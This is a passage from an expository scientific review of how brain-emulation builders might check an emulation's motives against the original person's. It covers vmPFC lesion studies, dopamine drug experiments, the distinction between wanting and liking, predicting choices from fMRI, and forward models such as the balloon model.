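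*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used a stricter test from economics. Suppose a shopper buys three apples and one juice when she could have afforded one apple and three juices. After prices change, she buys one apple and three juices, although three apples and one juice would have cost less. No fixed ranking of the two baskets can explain both purchases. People with vmPFC damage made more of these inconsistent choices. This evidence is not fully independent of Henri-Bhargava and colleagues' study, because seven patients took part in both.

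#### Unstable preferences or none

A person might choose in circles because they have no underlying ranking, or because their ranking keeps shifting. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to distinguish these by giving people the same choices 15 times. If someone always chooses by some ranking, even one that varies from moment to moment, their choices must satisfy this condition for any three items:

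P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a man picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over cocoa 90% of the time. If a mixture of rankings explains his choices, he must pick tea over cocoa at least 80% of the time. If he does so only 30% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain his choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.3 is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.

Thirteen patients with vmPFC damage each took the test with artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. None of their 39 results significantly violated the condition, whereas five of the 60 results from healthy people did. However, someone who chose by tossing a coin would also pass, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is 0.5, which is within the limit. Some patients chose one item over another all 15 times, which is stronger evidence that they had real preferences.

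The vmPFC patients' preferences were less steady, though. In a model of how people reach a decision, the random variation was 0.12 for these patients, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for patients with other frontal damage. When each choice appeared only once, the vmPFC patients chose inconsistently 9.9% of the time and healthy people 5.7%, a difference that only just reached significance in a one-tailed test. The patients with other frontal damage were nearly as inconsistent, at 9.1%, so this effect may not be specific to the vmPFC.

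The review *Economic and social values in the brain* also describes these effects as small and not always present. The vmPFC therefore seems to help keep preferences steady, but people can still have preferences after losing much of it. Yu and colleagues suggest that other regions, such as the striatum and hippocampus, may compensate. Their patients had a median of about ten years to adapt to the injury, so the results may understate what the vmPFC does in an intact brain.

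A fault in an emulation's vmPFC might leave its average preferences intact but make its choices less consistent. Researchers could easily miss this if they tested each choice only once, so they would need to repeat choices and compare how often the person and the emulation changed their minds.

#### Changes in particular motives

Other studies find larger changes in what patients want. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* reports an experiment in which 25 patients with vmPFC damage chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards. When the reward went to someone else, they chose to work less and exerted less force than either healthy people or patients with damage outside the vmPFC. Within the vmPFC, damage near the midline made people less helpful, while damage further to the side made them more helpful than patients with damage outside the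 vmPFC. Averaging the signal across the whole vmPFC could therefore hide two faults in an emulation that have opposite effects.

In *Does ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage really increase impulsiveness*, eight patients with vmPFC damage were put off more than healthy people by waiting for a reward, but less by a risk of not getting it. With so few patients, the size of either effect is uncertain.

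Some kinds of valuation may not need the vmPFC. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, tested 12 patients on artificial objects with several features. They argue that the region has a specific role in inferring or comparing values, rather than a general role in adding values up. The paper's full title refers to objects whose value depends on how their features combine. For example, orange juice and toothpaste are each pleasant alone but taste bad together.

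Researchers could also temporarily switch off an emulation's vmPFC and see whether its choices became erratic. They could compare the result only with patients who have vmPFC damage, because nobody would damage the original person's brain for the comparison. The experiment would also raise an ethical problem, because the emulation might be a person.

### Drugs that change dopamine

A drug can alter a healthy person's dopamine for a few hours. Pessiglione and colleagues gave 13 volunteers levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and 13 others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Another 13 had already taken a placebo. In the scanner, the volunteers learned which of two symbols had an 80% chance of winning £1 and which had a 20% chance. With another pair of symbols, they learned to avoid losing £1.

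The levodopa group won £66.70 on average and the haloperidol group £61.00, but their losses did not differ significantly. The striatum's response to prediction errors also differed between the groups when people could win money, but not when they could lose it.

The researchers then checked whether the brain signals could explain the choices. They took the gap between the striatum's responses to positive and negative errors in the placebo group as equivalent to £1. By this measure, £1 had an effective value of £1.29 on levodopa and £0.71 on haloperidol. They put these amounts into the learning rule as R, and turned the learned values into choices with a second rule:

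chance of choosing A = e^(V_A / T) / (e^(V_A / T) + e^(V_B / T))

T, called the temperature, sets how random the choices are. Suppose T is 0.3 and the volunteers have fully learned the odds, so that V is 0.8 × R for the better symbol and 0.2 × R for the worse one. The rule then gives:

| Drug | R | V of better symbol | V of worse symbol | Chance of choosing the better symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
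| Levodopa | £1.29 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 93% |
| Placebo | £1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 88% |
| Haloperidol | £0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 81% |

With the temperature fitted to the volunteers' actual choices, the model reproduced the behaviour of both drug groups.

Under the second rule, the chance of choosing the better symbol would also be 81% if R stayed at £1 but T rose from 0.3 to 0.42. Choices alone therefore could not distinguish an emulation that cared less about money from one that cared just as much but chose more carelessly. The striatum's response could in principle distinguish them, if it reflects R.

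#### Attempts to repeat the result

Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, tried to replicate the part of the experiment in which people could win money. They gave 31 men levodopa, haloperidol and a placebo in different weeks, using somewhat higher drug doses than the original experiment. The men chose the better symbol 84% of the time on either drug and 87% on the placebo. The ventral striatum responded to prediction errors as expected, but neither drug detectably changed its response.

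Chakroun and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they left out the trials with losses. When wins and losses are mixed, people start out expecting about zero, so early wins produce only positive prediction errors. When people can only win, they start out expecting to win something, so getting nothing produces a negative error. This might have hidden an effect of the drugs. But the original groups were small, and I am at least as inclined as a sceptical reader to think the original result was due to chance.

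The one consistent effect was that both drugs lowered the amount of evidence people needed, in a model where people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. The drugs may have had the same effect because haloperidol, at low doses, may mainly block the receptors that dopamine neurons use to limit their own output, which could raise dopamine instead of lowering it.

Later studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* points out that Pessiglione and colleagues found a stronger signal on levodopa only compared with haloperidol, not with the placebo. It also describes an experiment in which levodopa weakened the ventral striatum's response to positive errors, and two others in which stimulants weakened the response to prediction errors. Another study found a stronger response on levodopa, but in older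 adults, whose dopamine systems often work less well.

The effect of dopamine drugs may depend on how much dopamine a person already has. *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention* describes the "dopamine overdose" hypothesis, which holds that extra dopamine helps people who have too little and can harm those who already have enough. In *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility*, two dopamine drugs reversed a deficit in learning from positive feedback in people with stimulant addiction, but did not affect this kind of learning in healthy people.

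Pessiglione and colleagues note that dopamine treatment for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling, overeating and hypersexuality. Dopamine can evidently change motives, at least in people with the disease, but it remains doubtful whether it does so through the prediction errors that researchers measure in the striatum.

### Wanting and liking

Even a dopamine signal that helps to cause motivation might reveal little about pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes experiments in which Kent Berridge and his colleagues measured how much rats liked a taste from the animals' immediate reactions to it. They found that dopamine mattered for pursuing a reward but not for enjoying it. Before these experiments, they had thought, like most researchers in the 1980s, that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward.

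They called these two processes "wanting" and "liking". *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting", in quotation marks, means an urge triggered by cues such as the smell of food, whereas ordinary wanting involves having a goal in mind. A smoker who wants to quit may still have a strong urge to smoke, even if smoking gives them little pleasure.

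Human studies support the same conclusion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that when researchers blocked people's dopamine receptors, or lowered their dopamine through diet, people said they wanted less of a food or drug but rated it just as pleasurable. These are self-reports, and a rating scale could miss a small loss of pleasure. The distinction between wanting and pleasure also helps to explain addiction. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that if dopamine caused pleasure, a more sensitive dopamine system should let people with addictions get the same enjoyment from less of the drug, but this doesn't happen.

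Suppose a woman loves coffee, and her emulation has the same dopamine response to its smell. The emulation might seek out coffee as eagerly as she did but not enjoy it. Researchers would have to record how much she enjoyed the coffee while drinking it, separately from how hard she would work to get it. A brain signal for enjoyment would be harder to obtain if, as Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson think, liking depends on smaller and more fragile systems that do not need dopamine.

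### Stimulating value regions

Electrical stimulation can test a specific brain area more directly than a drug that spreads throughout the brain. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that a weak current in the OFC of monkeys disrupted their comparison of two juices without altering the value of either offer. For example, a monkey that values one drop of grape juice as much as two drops of apple juice would keep that exchange rate on average during stimulation, but would pick the worse offer more often. Yu and colleagues found something similar in their patients, who kept their preferences but followed them less reliably.

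Human stimulation has a practical advantage for checking an emulation, because some patients already have electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for treatment. A patient could do the same task with the current on and off. Researchers would know where the electrode was and how much current it delivered, so they could apply a simulated current at the same place in the emulation. They would still need to model how the current spread through the tissue and which fibres it activated. The current would also need to change the patient's choices measurably, because an emulation could easily match a patient whose choices stayed the same.

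### Matching changes as well as resting signals

The same approach could work without surgery. Researchers could record how a person's signals and choices shift after a mild drug, a missed meal or a poor night's sleep, then make the corresponding change in the emulation and compare the shifts:

shift = response after the change − response before it

This is a harder test than matching a resting signal, because different mechanisms can produce the same signal at rest. Suppose that a person's reward signal depends on their dopamine level, d, and is strongest when d is 2:

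signal = 10 − (d − 2)²

Suppose Ben's dopamine level is 1 and his emulation's is 3, but both have a resting signal of 9. A drug that raises both dopamine levels by 1 increases Ben's signal to 10 and reduces the emulation's to 6. If the builders had adjusted the emulation until its resting signal matched Ben's, only the drug would reveal the error in its dopamine level.

Subtracting also removes constant errors in the forward model, though not errors that multiply the signal. If the synthetic scan is always 2 units too high, the error is the same before and after the change and cancels out.

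However, shifts are noisier than the signals themselves. Suppose each session varies around a person's average with a standard deviation of 3 units, as in the earlier example of an ICC of 0.10. The difference between two sessions then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 units. To measure a shift of 2 units with a standard error of 1, researchers would need 18 pairs of sessions. If much of the variation came from differences between days, they could use fewer pairs by recording before and after the change on the same day.

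It is also hard to know what change to the emulation corresponds to giving the person a drug. An emulation can't absorb a pill, so its builders must decide how much of the drug reaches each receptor. If they assumed that a low dose of haloperidol reduces dopamine when it increases it, a faithful emulation would shift in the wrong direction and fail the test. If they instead adjusted the simulated dose until the shift matched the person's, almost any emulation might pass. They should set the dose from other evidence, such as scans showing how many receptors the drug occupies, and then test several doses without further adjustment.

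Researchers could use hunger or fatigue instead of a drug, but the emulation would then also need the hormones and bodily signals involved. Someone who knows they have taken a stimulant may feel more alert simply because they expect to, so the person should have some sessions with a placebo, and neither the person nor the emulation should know which condition they are in.

A shift, like a resting signal, can identify a person only if it differs between people and recurs in the same person. Losing interest in food after a large meal would be of little use, because most people do. The drug studies suggest that people differ in how they respond to dopamine drugs, but Chakroun and colleagues tested each man only once on each drug, so their study cannot show whether he would respond the same way again.

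## Which differences in motives the signals can reveal

Even a signal that recurs reliably in one person will show some changes of motive better than others. An emulation might learn from rewards faster than its original did, want everything a bit less, or want the wrong things. Researchers can simulate a learner whose motives they set, to explore how each change would affect a recording, and then check whether the usual analysis recovers the settings.

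### How quickly someone learns

The usual search for prediction errors in a scan relies on an estimate of the person's learning rate, α. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, found that a wrong estimate matters surprisingly little for finding the signal.

Suppose two people both start out expecting a reward of 0.5, then receive 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0:

| Reward | Error if α = 0.2 | Error if α = 0.6 |
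|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0 | −0.68 | −0.92 |
| 1 | +0.46 | +0.63 |
| 0 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The person with the higher α learns three times as fast, but the two sets of errors have a correlation of about 0.98. The errors are so similar because both people received the same rewards, which vary much more than their expectations do.

Wilson and Niv derived the correlation for a long task in which the odds never change:

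correlation of errors = (α₁ + α₂) × √((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2 × (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂))

For learning rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.93. It never falls below about 0.7, even if one person barely learns and the other goes entirely by the latest reward. The expectation itself, V, is better for telling the two people apart, because their V signals would have a correlation of 0.81 at the same two learning rates, and this can fall almost to zero at extreme rates.

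Wilson and Niv then reanalysed scans of 16 people who had been choosing between symbols, one of which paid either nothing or 40 cents with equal odds. They modelled activity in the nucleus accumbens using 100 learning rates, from 0.01 to 1. For most of the volunteers, the best rate made the data at most about seven times as probable as the worst rate did, which is weak evidence for one rate over another. A scan like this could not show that an emulation learned at the wrong speed.

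The learning rate mattered more in another experiment, where 16 people made 300 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The signal in the vmPFC was much stronger relative to the noise, and the best-fitting rate averaged 0.36. The region's activity seemed to follow prediction errors when the assumed rate was low and value when it was high. If researchers assumed one rate for a person and another for the emulation, they could conclude that the region's function had changed.

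#### When a faster learner looks like a keener one

A wrong learning rate matters more when researchers compare the size of a signal between people. In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, Katahira and Toyama (2021) simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4. Everyone's brain responded equally strongly to prediction errors. They then analysed both groups with a rate of 0.3, because several psychiatric studies have used one rate for everybody. The patients' response appeared 0.68 standard deviations weaker.

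The same mistake could make an emulation that differs from its original only in learning faster look as if it cares more about rewards. Researchers could avoid this by fitting the two parts of the error, reward and expectation, separately. When Katahira and Toyama did so, the groups did not differ significantly in their response to the reward, but they differed by 1.96 standard deviations in their response to the expectation.

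Suppose Ruth has an α of 0.2 and researchers assume 0.3 for both her and her emulation. For a long task with fixed odds and no noise, Wilson and Niv's equations give these results:

| | Response to reward | Response to expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Emulation that learns twice as fast | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Emulation that responds 20% more strongly | 1.20 | 0.93 |

Faster learning changes only the response to expectation, while a stronger response raises both numbers by the same proportion. In a real scan, noise would blur this pattern. Katahira and Toyama also warn that a model can give misleading results if it leaves something out. For example, people differ in how quickly they forget what an option was worth, and an analysis that ignores forgetting can make this look like a difference in how they respond to prediction errors.

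It is usually easier to compare learning rates using choices than brain signals. However, Wilson and Niv point out that the rate that best describes someone's behaviour may not belong to any one brain area, because several processes with different rates could produce the behaviour together. An emulation could therefore match Ruth's overall rate with a different mix of processes, so it is worth checking the brain signals too.

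### How much someone wants things overall

The size of a value signal depends on how much the person wants something and on how strongly the recording responds to that value:

signal = gain × value

A gain of 2 and a value of 5 give the same signal, 10, as a gain of 1 and a value of 10, so the signal alone cannot distinguish them. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, consider it likely that the BOLD signal rises more steeply with neural activity in some people than in others. This complicates any comparison between living people, which is the subject of *Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging* (Lebreton, 2019). An emulation's builders would set part of the gain when they wrote the forward model, so they could hide a loss of motivation without realising it.

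Webb and colleagues' own equation also has a constant and an error term:

signal = a + gain × value + error

Leaving the error aside, the constant makes even ratios between signals unreliable. If a book is worth 2 to someone, a concert 4 and a bicycle 8, then with a constant of 1 and a gain of 3 the signals are 7, 13 and 25. The bicycle is worth four times as much as the book, but its signal is less than four times as large. The signals do preserve the order of the items and the relative size of the gaps between them. The gap between the bicycle and the concert is twice the gap between the concert and the book, both in values (4 and 2) and in signals (12 and 6).

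Suppose Dev's emulation wants everything half as much as Dev did. If its gain were twice as high, its recordings would be identical to his. Its bids would not reveal the change either. It would still offer $3 for a biscuit, because money would have lost half its appeal too. But it might be less willing to get up and fetch one. A task that offers rewards for physical effort, like the one patients with vmPFC damage did, would be a better test, provided effort is as unpleasant for the emulation as it was for Dev.

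#### Adapting to what is on offer

The gain can also change within one person. *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation* summarises a gambling experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, in which activity in the reward areas of 14 people depended strongly on the range of possible outcomes. A $5 prize may produce a larger response when it is the best available than when the person could have won $50.

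If the brain adapted completely, the signal would depend only on where an item falls between the worst and best on offer:

signal = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Halving every value would then leave every signal unchanged, so a general loss of drive would be invisible even with a perfect forward model.

Adaptation could also mislead researchers about which item's value has changed. Suppose Nora is shown a donation to her favourite charity, which is worth 8 to her, a holiday worth 4 and a blank card worth 0. Her signals for them are 1, 0.5 and 0. If her emulation no longer cares about the charity, the holiday becomes the most valuable item and its signal rises from 0.5 to 1. The emulation would seem to value the holiday more than Nora does, although it values it exactly as much.

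People's choices show signs of adaptation too. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, which compares economic preferences worldwide, models it by multiplying a ten-point prize by a number, v, between 0 and 1, so a person with a v of 0.1 treats the prize as if it were worth one point. Researchers could estimate v separately for the person and the emulation from their choices, then check whether the two adapt to the same extent. They could also include a few items in both a session with a narrow range of values and one with a wide range, to see how much the signals for those items change.

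### What someone wants most

The average size of a signal reveals almost nothing about what a person cares about. Suppose a copy of Nora reverses her two main values, so that the holiday is worth 8 and the charity 4. Their averages are both 6, but Nora would give up her holiday to help the charity and the copy would not.

Researchers should therefore compare the signals item by item. A correlation across items is a convenient summary, because neither the gain nor the constant affects it. With three more items, the values might be:

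| Item | Nora | Copy with two values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 8 | 4 |
| Holiday | 4 | 8 |
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 6 |
| Concert | 5 | 5 |
| Chocolate | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The averages match, but the correlation is only 0.20. A copy with all of Nora's values and twice her gain would have a correlation of 1.

Testing many items covers more of a person's motives, but it can also make an important change harder to detect. If Nora had rated 100 items with the same spread of values, reversing the charity and the holiday would lower the correlation only from 1 to 0.96. Noise in the recordings would easily hide a drop that small. Researchers would have to choose the items that mattered most to Nora in advance, record her response to each one many times, and check those items individually.

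Most people prefer chocolate to raw onion, so a stranger's profile could correlate highly with Nora's if the list contained many items like these. It would be better to use items that people disagree about, and to subtract the average person's response to each item before comparing the profiles.

If an emulation has lost one of the person's concerns, its signal for that item should be low, but only a recording that includes the item can show this. If Nora's emulation had stopped caring about her sister, testing it with snacks and gambles would not reveal the change, however many were used. The recordings should also include threats and losses, since a person may seldom think about their sister's health until it is in danger.

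New aims are harder to find. Suppose the emulation wants above all to make copies of itself. Nobody would have thought to measure Nora's interest in this, and a test of her favourite things would not include it. Researchers could show both of them many things and look for any that leave Nora indifferent but produce a strong response in the emulation. They could also give the emulation free time and watch what it does. Even then, a strong response to something new might come from Nora's old motives. If Nora had always feared death, for example, her emulation might well take an interest in backup copies of itself.

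### How well brain signals predict choices

All of this assumes that a recording can show which of two things a person prefers. Several teams have tested this by predicting choices from brain activity, and their results suggest how much detail a value profile could contain.

Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, scanned people who were only looking at goods, then used the scans to predict which ones they would choose later. According to Webb and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, twelve people saw 20 goods 11 times each over about an hour. Outside the scanner, they then chose between the goods in every possible pair, twice. The researchers ranked the goods by the brain activity they had produced and predicted that people would choose the higher-ranked one. The predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 83% of the time for the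 pairs furthest apart in the ranking.

Past choices were a far better predictor. When the volunteers faced the same choice again, they gave the same answer in 90.7% of pairs.

If Nora's scans were as noisy as these, the charity and the holiday might easily appear in the wrong order even if nothing about her had changed. Scanning could reveal a widespread reordering of her values, but it would probably miss a single reversed pair unless the two items were far apart in value or she had seen them very many times.

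Webb and colleagues found that measurement error accounted for over 95% of the variance in their model, although they caution that it does not fit the structure of the error exactly. Once they allowed for this error, the relationship between brain activity and choice was about five times as steep. Ignoring the error therefore makes value signals look less connected to choice than they are. They also found that people were less likely to change their minds about a pair of goods when the two produced very different signals. A scan may therefore contain some information about how firm a preference is that a single choice does not.

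Brain activity predicted choices "barely on par" with price and quality ratings, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. This is only weak evidence that the scans added information, because the researchers tested the model on the same choices they had used to fit it, and an extra predictor nearly always improves that kind of fit.

#### Choices between new items

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, object that Levy and colleagues' volunteers also made occasional decisions about buying the same goods during the scan, which might have encouraged them to treat the viewing as shopping. In their own experiment, the volunteers did not know they would have to choose. The researchers scanned 35 hungry people and got usable data from the 27 who kept still enough. Each person saw 100 snacks three times, then chose one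 snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack in only one pair.

The researchers trained a program on a person's brain activity and choices for 48 pairs of snacks, then used it to predict the choices for the other two pairs. They repeated this with different pairs left out. A program trained and tested on the same snacks could learn to recognise the brain's response to a picture of a pretzel and predict the choice from that, without detecting the pretzel's value. Leaving out the test pairs prevents this. Otherwise, an emulation with a good visual system but the wrong tastes might pass the test.

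For just over half of the volunteers, the predictions were right 68.2% of the time, and the program's probabilities were fairly accurate. When it gave one choice a probability 10 percentage points higher than another, people made that choice about 8 points more often. For the other volunteers, accuracy was below 60% and not significantly better than guessing. Smith and colleagues separated these groups after seeing the results, so the 68.2% probably overstates the method's accuracy. Webb and colleagues give an overall rate of 61%.

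Luck alone is unlikely to explain a score of 68%. With 50 pairs, someone who guessed would score within about 7 percentage points of 50% roughly two-thirds of the time, and would very rarely reach 68%. Some people may have clearer value signals, or they may have paid more attention to the 300 pictures of snacks. In either case, researchers would need to show that they could predict a living person's choices from that person's signals before using the signals to judge an emulation.

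Smith and colleagues state that they did not test whether brain activity added anything to what people could have told them. They asked for ratings of how much the volunteers liked each snack only after the volunteers had made their choices.

Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy. The most predictive regions were a part of the frontal lobe linked to healthy food choices and a part of the visual cortex. Activity in the visual area could reflect the packages' appearance more than how much people wanted the food. The abstract does not compare the scans with ratings.

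#### Checking what people report

In 2009, Krajbich and colleagues used brain signals to check the values people reported in a public-goods game. Players in such a game share the cost of something everyone can enjoy, so each has a reason to understate how much they value it. According to Webb and colleagues, the method classified people's values with 60% accuracy, whereas guessing between two categories would give 50%.

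Here the researchers used the brain data to check people's own reports, so the data did not have to predict better than the reports did. This might be the best use for value signals in an emulation too. An emulation would remember how its original answered a questionnaire, and it might have strong reasons to give the same answers, such as keeping its original's name and savings. Faking a pattern of activity in its own striatum would be much harder.

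One classification with 60% accuracy would be weak evidence. If researchers could classify the same motive 25 times, and the errors were independent, the majority result would be right about 85% of the time. But a fault in the forward model would probably affect all 25 classifications in the same way.

#### Forecasting groups

Webb and colleagues also mention studies that extend the approach to whole markets, including one by Genevsky and colleagues in 2017. A crowd's behavior is easier to forecast in one respect, because noise that differs from person to person tends to cancel out. For example, Smith and colleagues predicted the average value that their volunteers placed on a new snack more accurately than they predicted individual choices, even those of the people for whom the method worked.

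They also had moderate success applying the relationship between brain activity and value from one group to another. The meaning of a signal therefore seems to be partly the same in different people, which should help with interpreting an emulation's signals. But averaging over a group removes the differences in taste that distinguish Nora's profile, so a successful market forecast is not evidence that scans can identify her motives.

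### Matching changes to signals

Nobody has tried to detect any of these changes in an emulation. The table lists the signals and tests that look most promising, based on the simulations and the experiments on living people.

| Change in the emulation | What would be most likely to show it | What could hide or imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| It learns faster or slower | Choices; the response to expectation when odds are fixed; prediction errors when payoffs drift slowly | Prediction errors barely change when odds are fixed; one assumed α for both can make a faster learner look keener |
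| It wants everything more or less | Effort for rewards, alongside the responses to reward and expectation | An unknown gain; adaptation to the range on offer; bids in money that has also lost its appeal |
| Its preferences are in a different order | Signals for many items that people disagree about, compared one by one; repeated choices between them | Equal averages; noise, especially for items of similar value |
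| It has lost a concern | A low signal for that item, or for a threat to it | A high correlation across many other items; no recording of the item during life |
| It has a new aim | A strong response to something that left the original indifferent; what it does when free to choose | A test made up only of the original's known interests; an old motive applied to new circumstances |

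## Turning simulated neural activity into synthetic recordings

An emulation produces spikes, currents and membrane voltages, but it has no blood or tissue for a scanner or electrode to measure. For all of these tests, researchers therefore have to convert its output into synthetic recordings before they can compare it with the person's BOLD signals, electrode voltages or dopamine estimates.

The builders know every simulated spike, so they can calculate what an instrument would have recorded from the emulation. Working backwards from the person's record wouldn't identify the spikes behind it, because many patterns of spikes would leave the same record. A voxel's signal might rise because 1,000 neurons each fired ten extra spikes or because 10,000 neurons each fired one. Blood flow also responds too slowly to follow rapid changes in firing. *TVB C++* (2024), which describes software for simulating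 whole brains, treats the conversion from electrical activity to BOLD as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones, so nobody can recover the fast changes from the filtered signal alone.

### From neural activity to a BOLD signal

The standard forward model for functional MRI is the balloon model, which treats small veins as balloons that swell when more blood flows in. Buxton and colleagues proposed it in 1998, and Friston and colleagues added the link between neural activity and blood flow in 2000. *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM* (Stephan, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2007) sets out the full chain of equations, and *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling* (2026) still uses essentially the same ones.

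There are five steps. Blood flow (f), blood volume (v) and deoxyhaemoglobin (q), which is haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen, all equal 1 at rest. First, neural activity, x, produces a signal, s, that widens the blood vessels:

ds/dt = x − κs − γ(f − 1)

The left side is how fast s changes. κ sets how quickly the signal fades, and γ sets how strongly extra blood flow suppresses it. The signal then changes the flow:

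df/dt = s

The veins swell when more blood enters than leaves:

τ × dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

Here τ is the average time blood takes to pass through the veins, and α describes how stiff they are. The next equation subtracts the deoxyhaemoglobin that leaves from the deoxyhaemoglobin that arrives:

τ × dq/dt = f × E(f)/E₀ − v^(1/α) × q/v

E₀ is the fraction of oxygen that the tissue takes from the blood at rest. When blood flows faster, the tissue takes a smaller fraction, E(f) = 1 − (1 − E₀)^(1/f). Finally, deoxyhaemoglobin weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when q falls:

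BOLD change = V₀ × [k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

V₀ is the share of the tissue taken up by venous blood at rest, and the three k values depend on the scanner and the vessels.

*Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* gives settings for a 3-tesla scanner. With these settings, if steady activity raises blood flow by 50%, blood volume rises by 14%, the fraction of oxygen extracted falls from 34% to 24%, deoxyhaemoglobin falls by 19%, and the BOLD signal rises by 1.6%. If blood flow instead rises by 100%, the BOLD signal rises by only 2.5%, so a reward that produced twice the increase in blood flow would produce less than twice the increase in signal.

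The same equations give the response to a small, very brief burst of activity. If κ is 0.65 and γ is 0.41 per second, flow oscillates about 0.09 times a second as it settles, which is the rate that *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function* gives for the standard model. The times after the burst are then:

| | Peak | Back to resting level | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow | 1.9 s | 5.7 s | 7.6 s |
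| BOLD signal | 3.3 s | 7.4 s | 9.3 s |

But according to *Separating vascular and neuronal effects of age on fMRI BOLD signals*, the response in people typically peaks at 5 to 6 seconds, and the dip afterwards lasts 20 to 30 seconds. With these settings, the response in a synthetic scan would therefore peak about two seconds earlier than in a typical person's real scan. The builders would have to adjust the settings, preferably to match the person being emulated.

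### Where the balloon model is uncertain

Some settings are hard to measure even in principle. One, ε, is the ratio of the scanner signal from inside the blood vessels to that from the surrounding tissue. Stephan and colleagues found published estimates ranging from 0.4 to 1.43. In their equations for a 1.5-tesla scanner, the BOLD response to a 50% rise in blood flow is about 1.6 times as large at the higher value as at the lower. When they compared eight versions of the model on signals from the visual areas of 12 people, the best version estimated ε separately for each brain region. That was sensible for their purpose, but if the builders of an emulation could choose ε freely, they could make a weak response to reward look like a strong one.

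It is also unclear which neural activity x should stand for. *TVB C++* uses the firing rate of excitatory neurons, while the adolescent study uses the activity of their synapses. *Neurovascular coupling* (2019) considers several other possibilities. Suppose a picture of a cake increases both excitation and inhibition reaching part of the vmPFC, so its neurons receive more input but fire no more than before. A forward model based on synapses would produce a response to the cake, but one based on firing would not.

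Maith, Dinkelbach and colleagues (2022), in *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy*, call this an unsolved problem, so their software lets researchers choose which quantity to use. It averages that quantity within each population of simulated neurons, then feeds the sum of these averages, weighted by population size, into the balloon model. Researchers can also substitute their own model. In one alternative, separate neural signals drive blood flow and oxygen use, because flow may depend partly on astrocytes, support cells that do not fire spikes. An emulation containing only neurons would lack any signal from astrocytes.

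The size of the BOLD signal depends strongly on how much oxygen use rises with blood flow. In the example above, oxygen use rises by only about 7% when flow rises by 50%. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) cites classic measurements in sensory areas in which flow rose two to four times as much as oxygen use, in percentage terms. At those ratios, oxygen use would rise by about 12% to 25% when flow rises by 50%. If oxygen use rose by 20%, the BOLD signal would rise by 0.7% instead of 1.6%.

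Epp and colleagues measured BOLD signals, blood flow and oxygen use in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their lives. In about 40% of the voxels where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. During arithmetic, this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. A second experiment with ten people, which used the same voxel size for every measurement, again gave 40%.

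The mismatch was also common in the default mode network, which overlaps with value regions in the vmPFC. A faithful emulation's neurons could become more active there while the original's BOLD signal fell. An ordinary balloon model would then produce a rising synthetic signal, and the emulation would seem to want something to which the original had been indifferent.

Oxygen use is estimated from several noisy scans, and it reflects the energy that neurons use, which may not track the activity that codes value. The tasks offered no rewards and the analysis covered only the cortex, so the results do not show how often the mismatch would occur in the ventral striatum. Even so, they make a single forward model for the whole brain hard to defend.

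### From currents to electrode voltages

Electrodes don't depend on blood flow, so the physics is simpler. Current that leaves a neuron raises the voltage in the fluid around it, and current that enters a neuron lowers it. If the fluid conducts equally well in all directions, the voltage at the electrode is:

φ = (1 / 4πσ) × Σ (I / r)

σ is the conductivity of the tissue, I is the current at each point on the neurons' membranes (positive if it flows out), r is the distance from that point to the electrode, and Σ means adding up all the points. With σ at 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of 1 nanoampere at a distance of 100 micrometres contributes about 2.7 microvolts.

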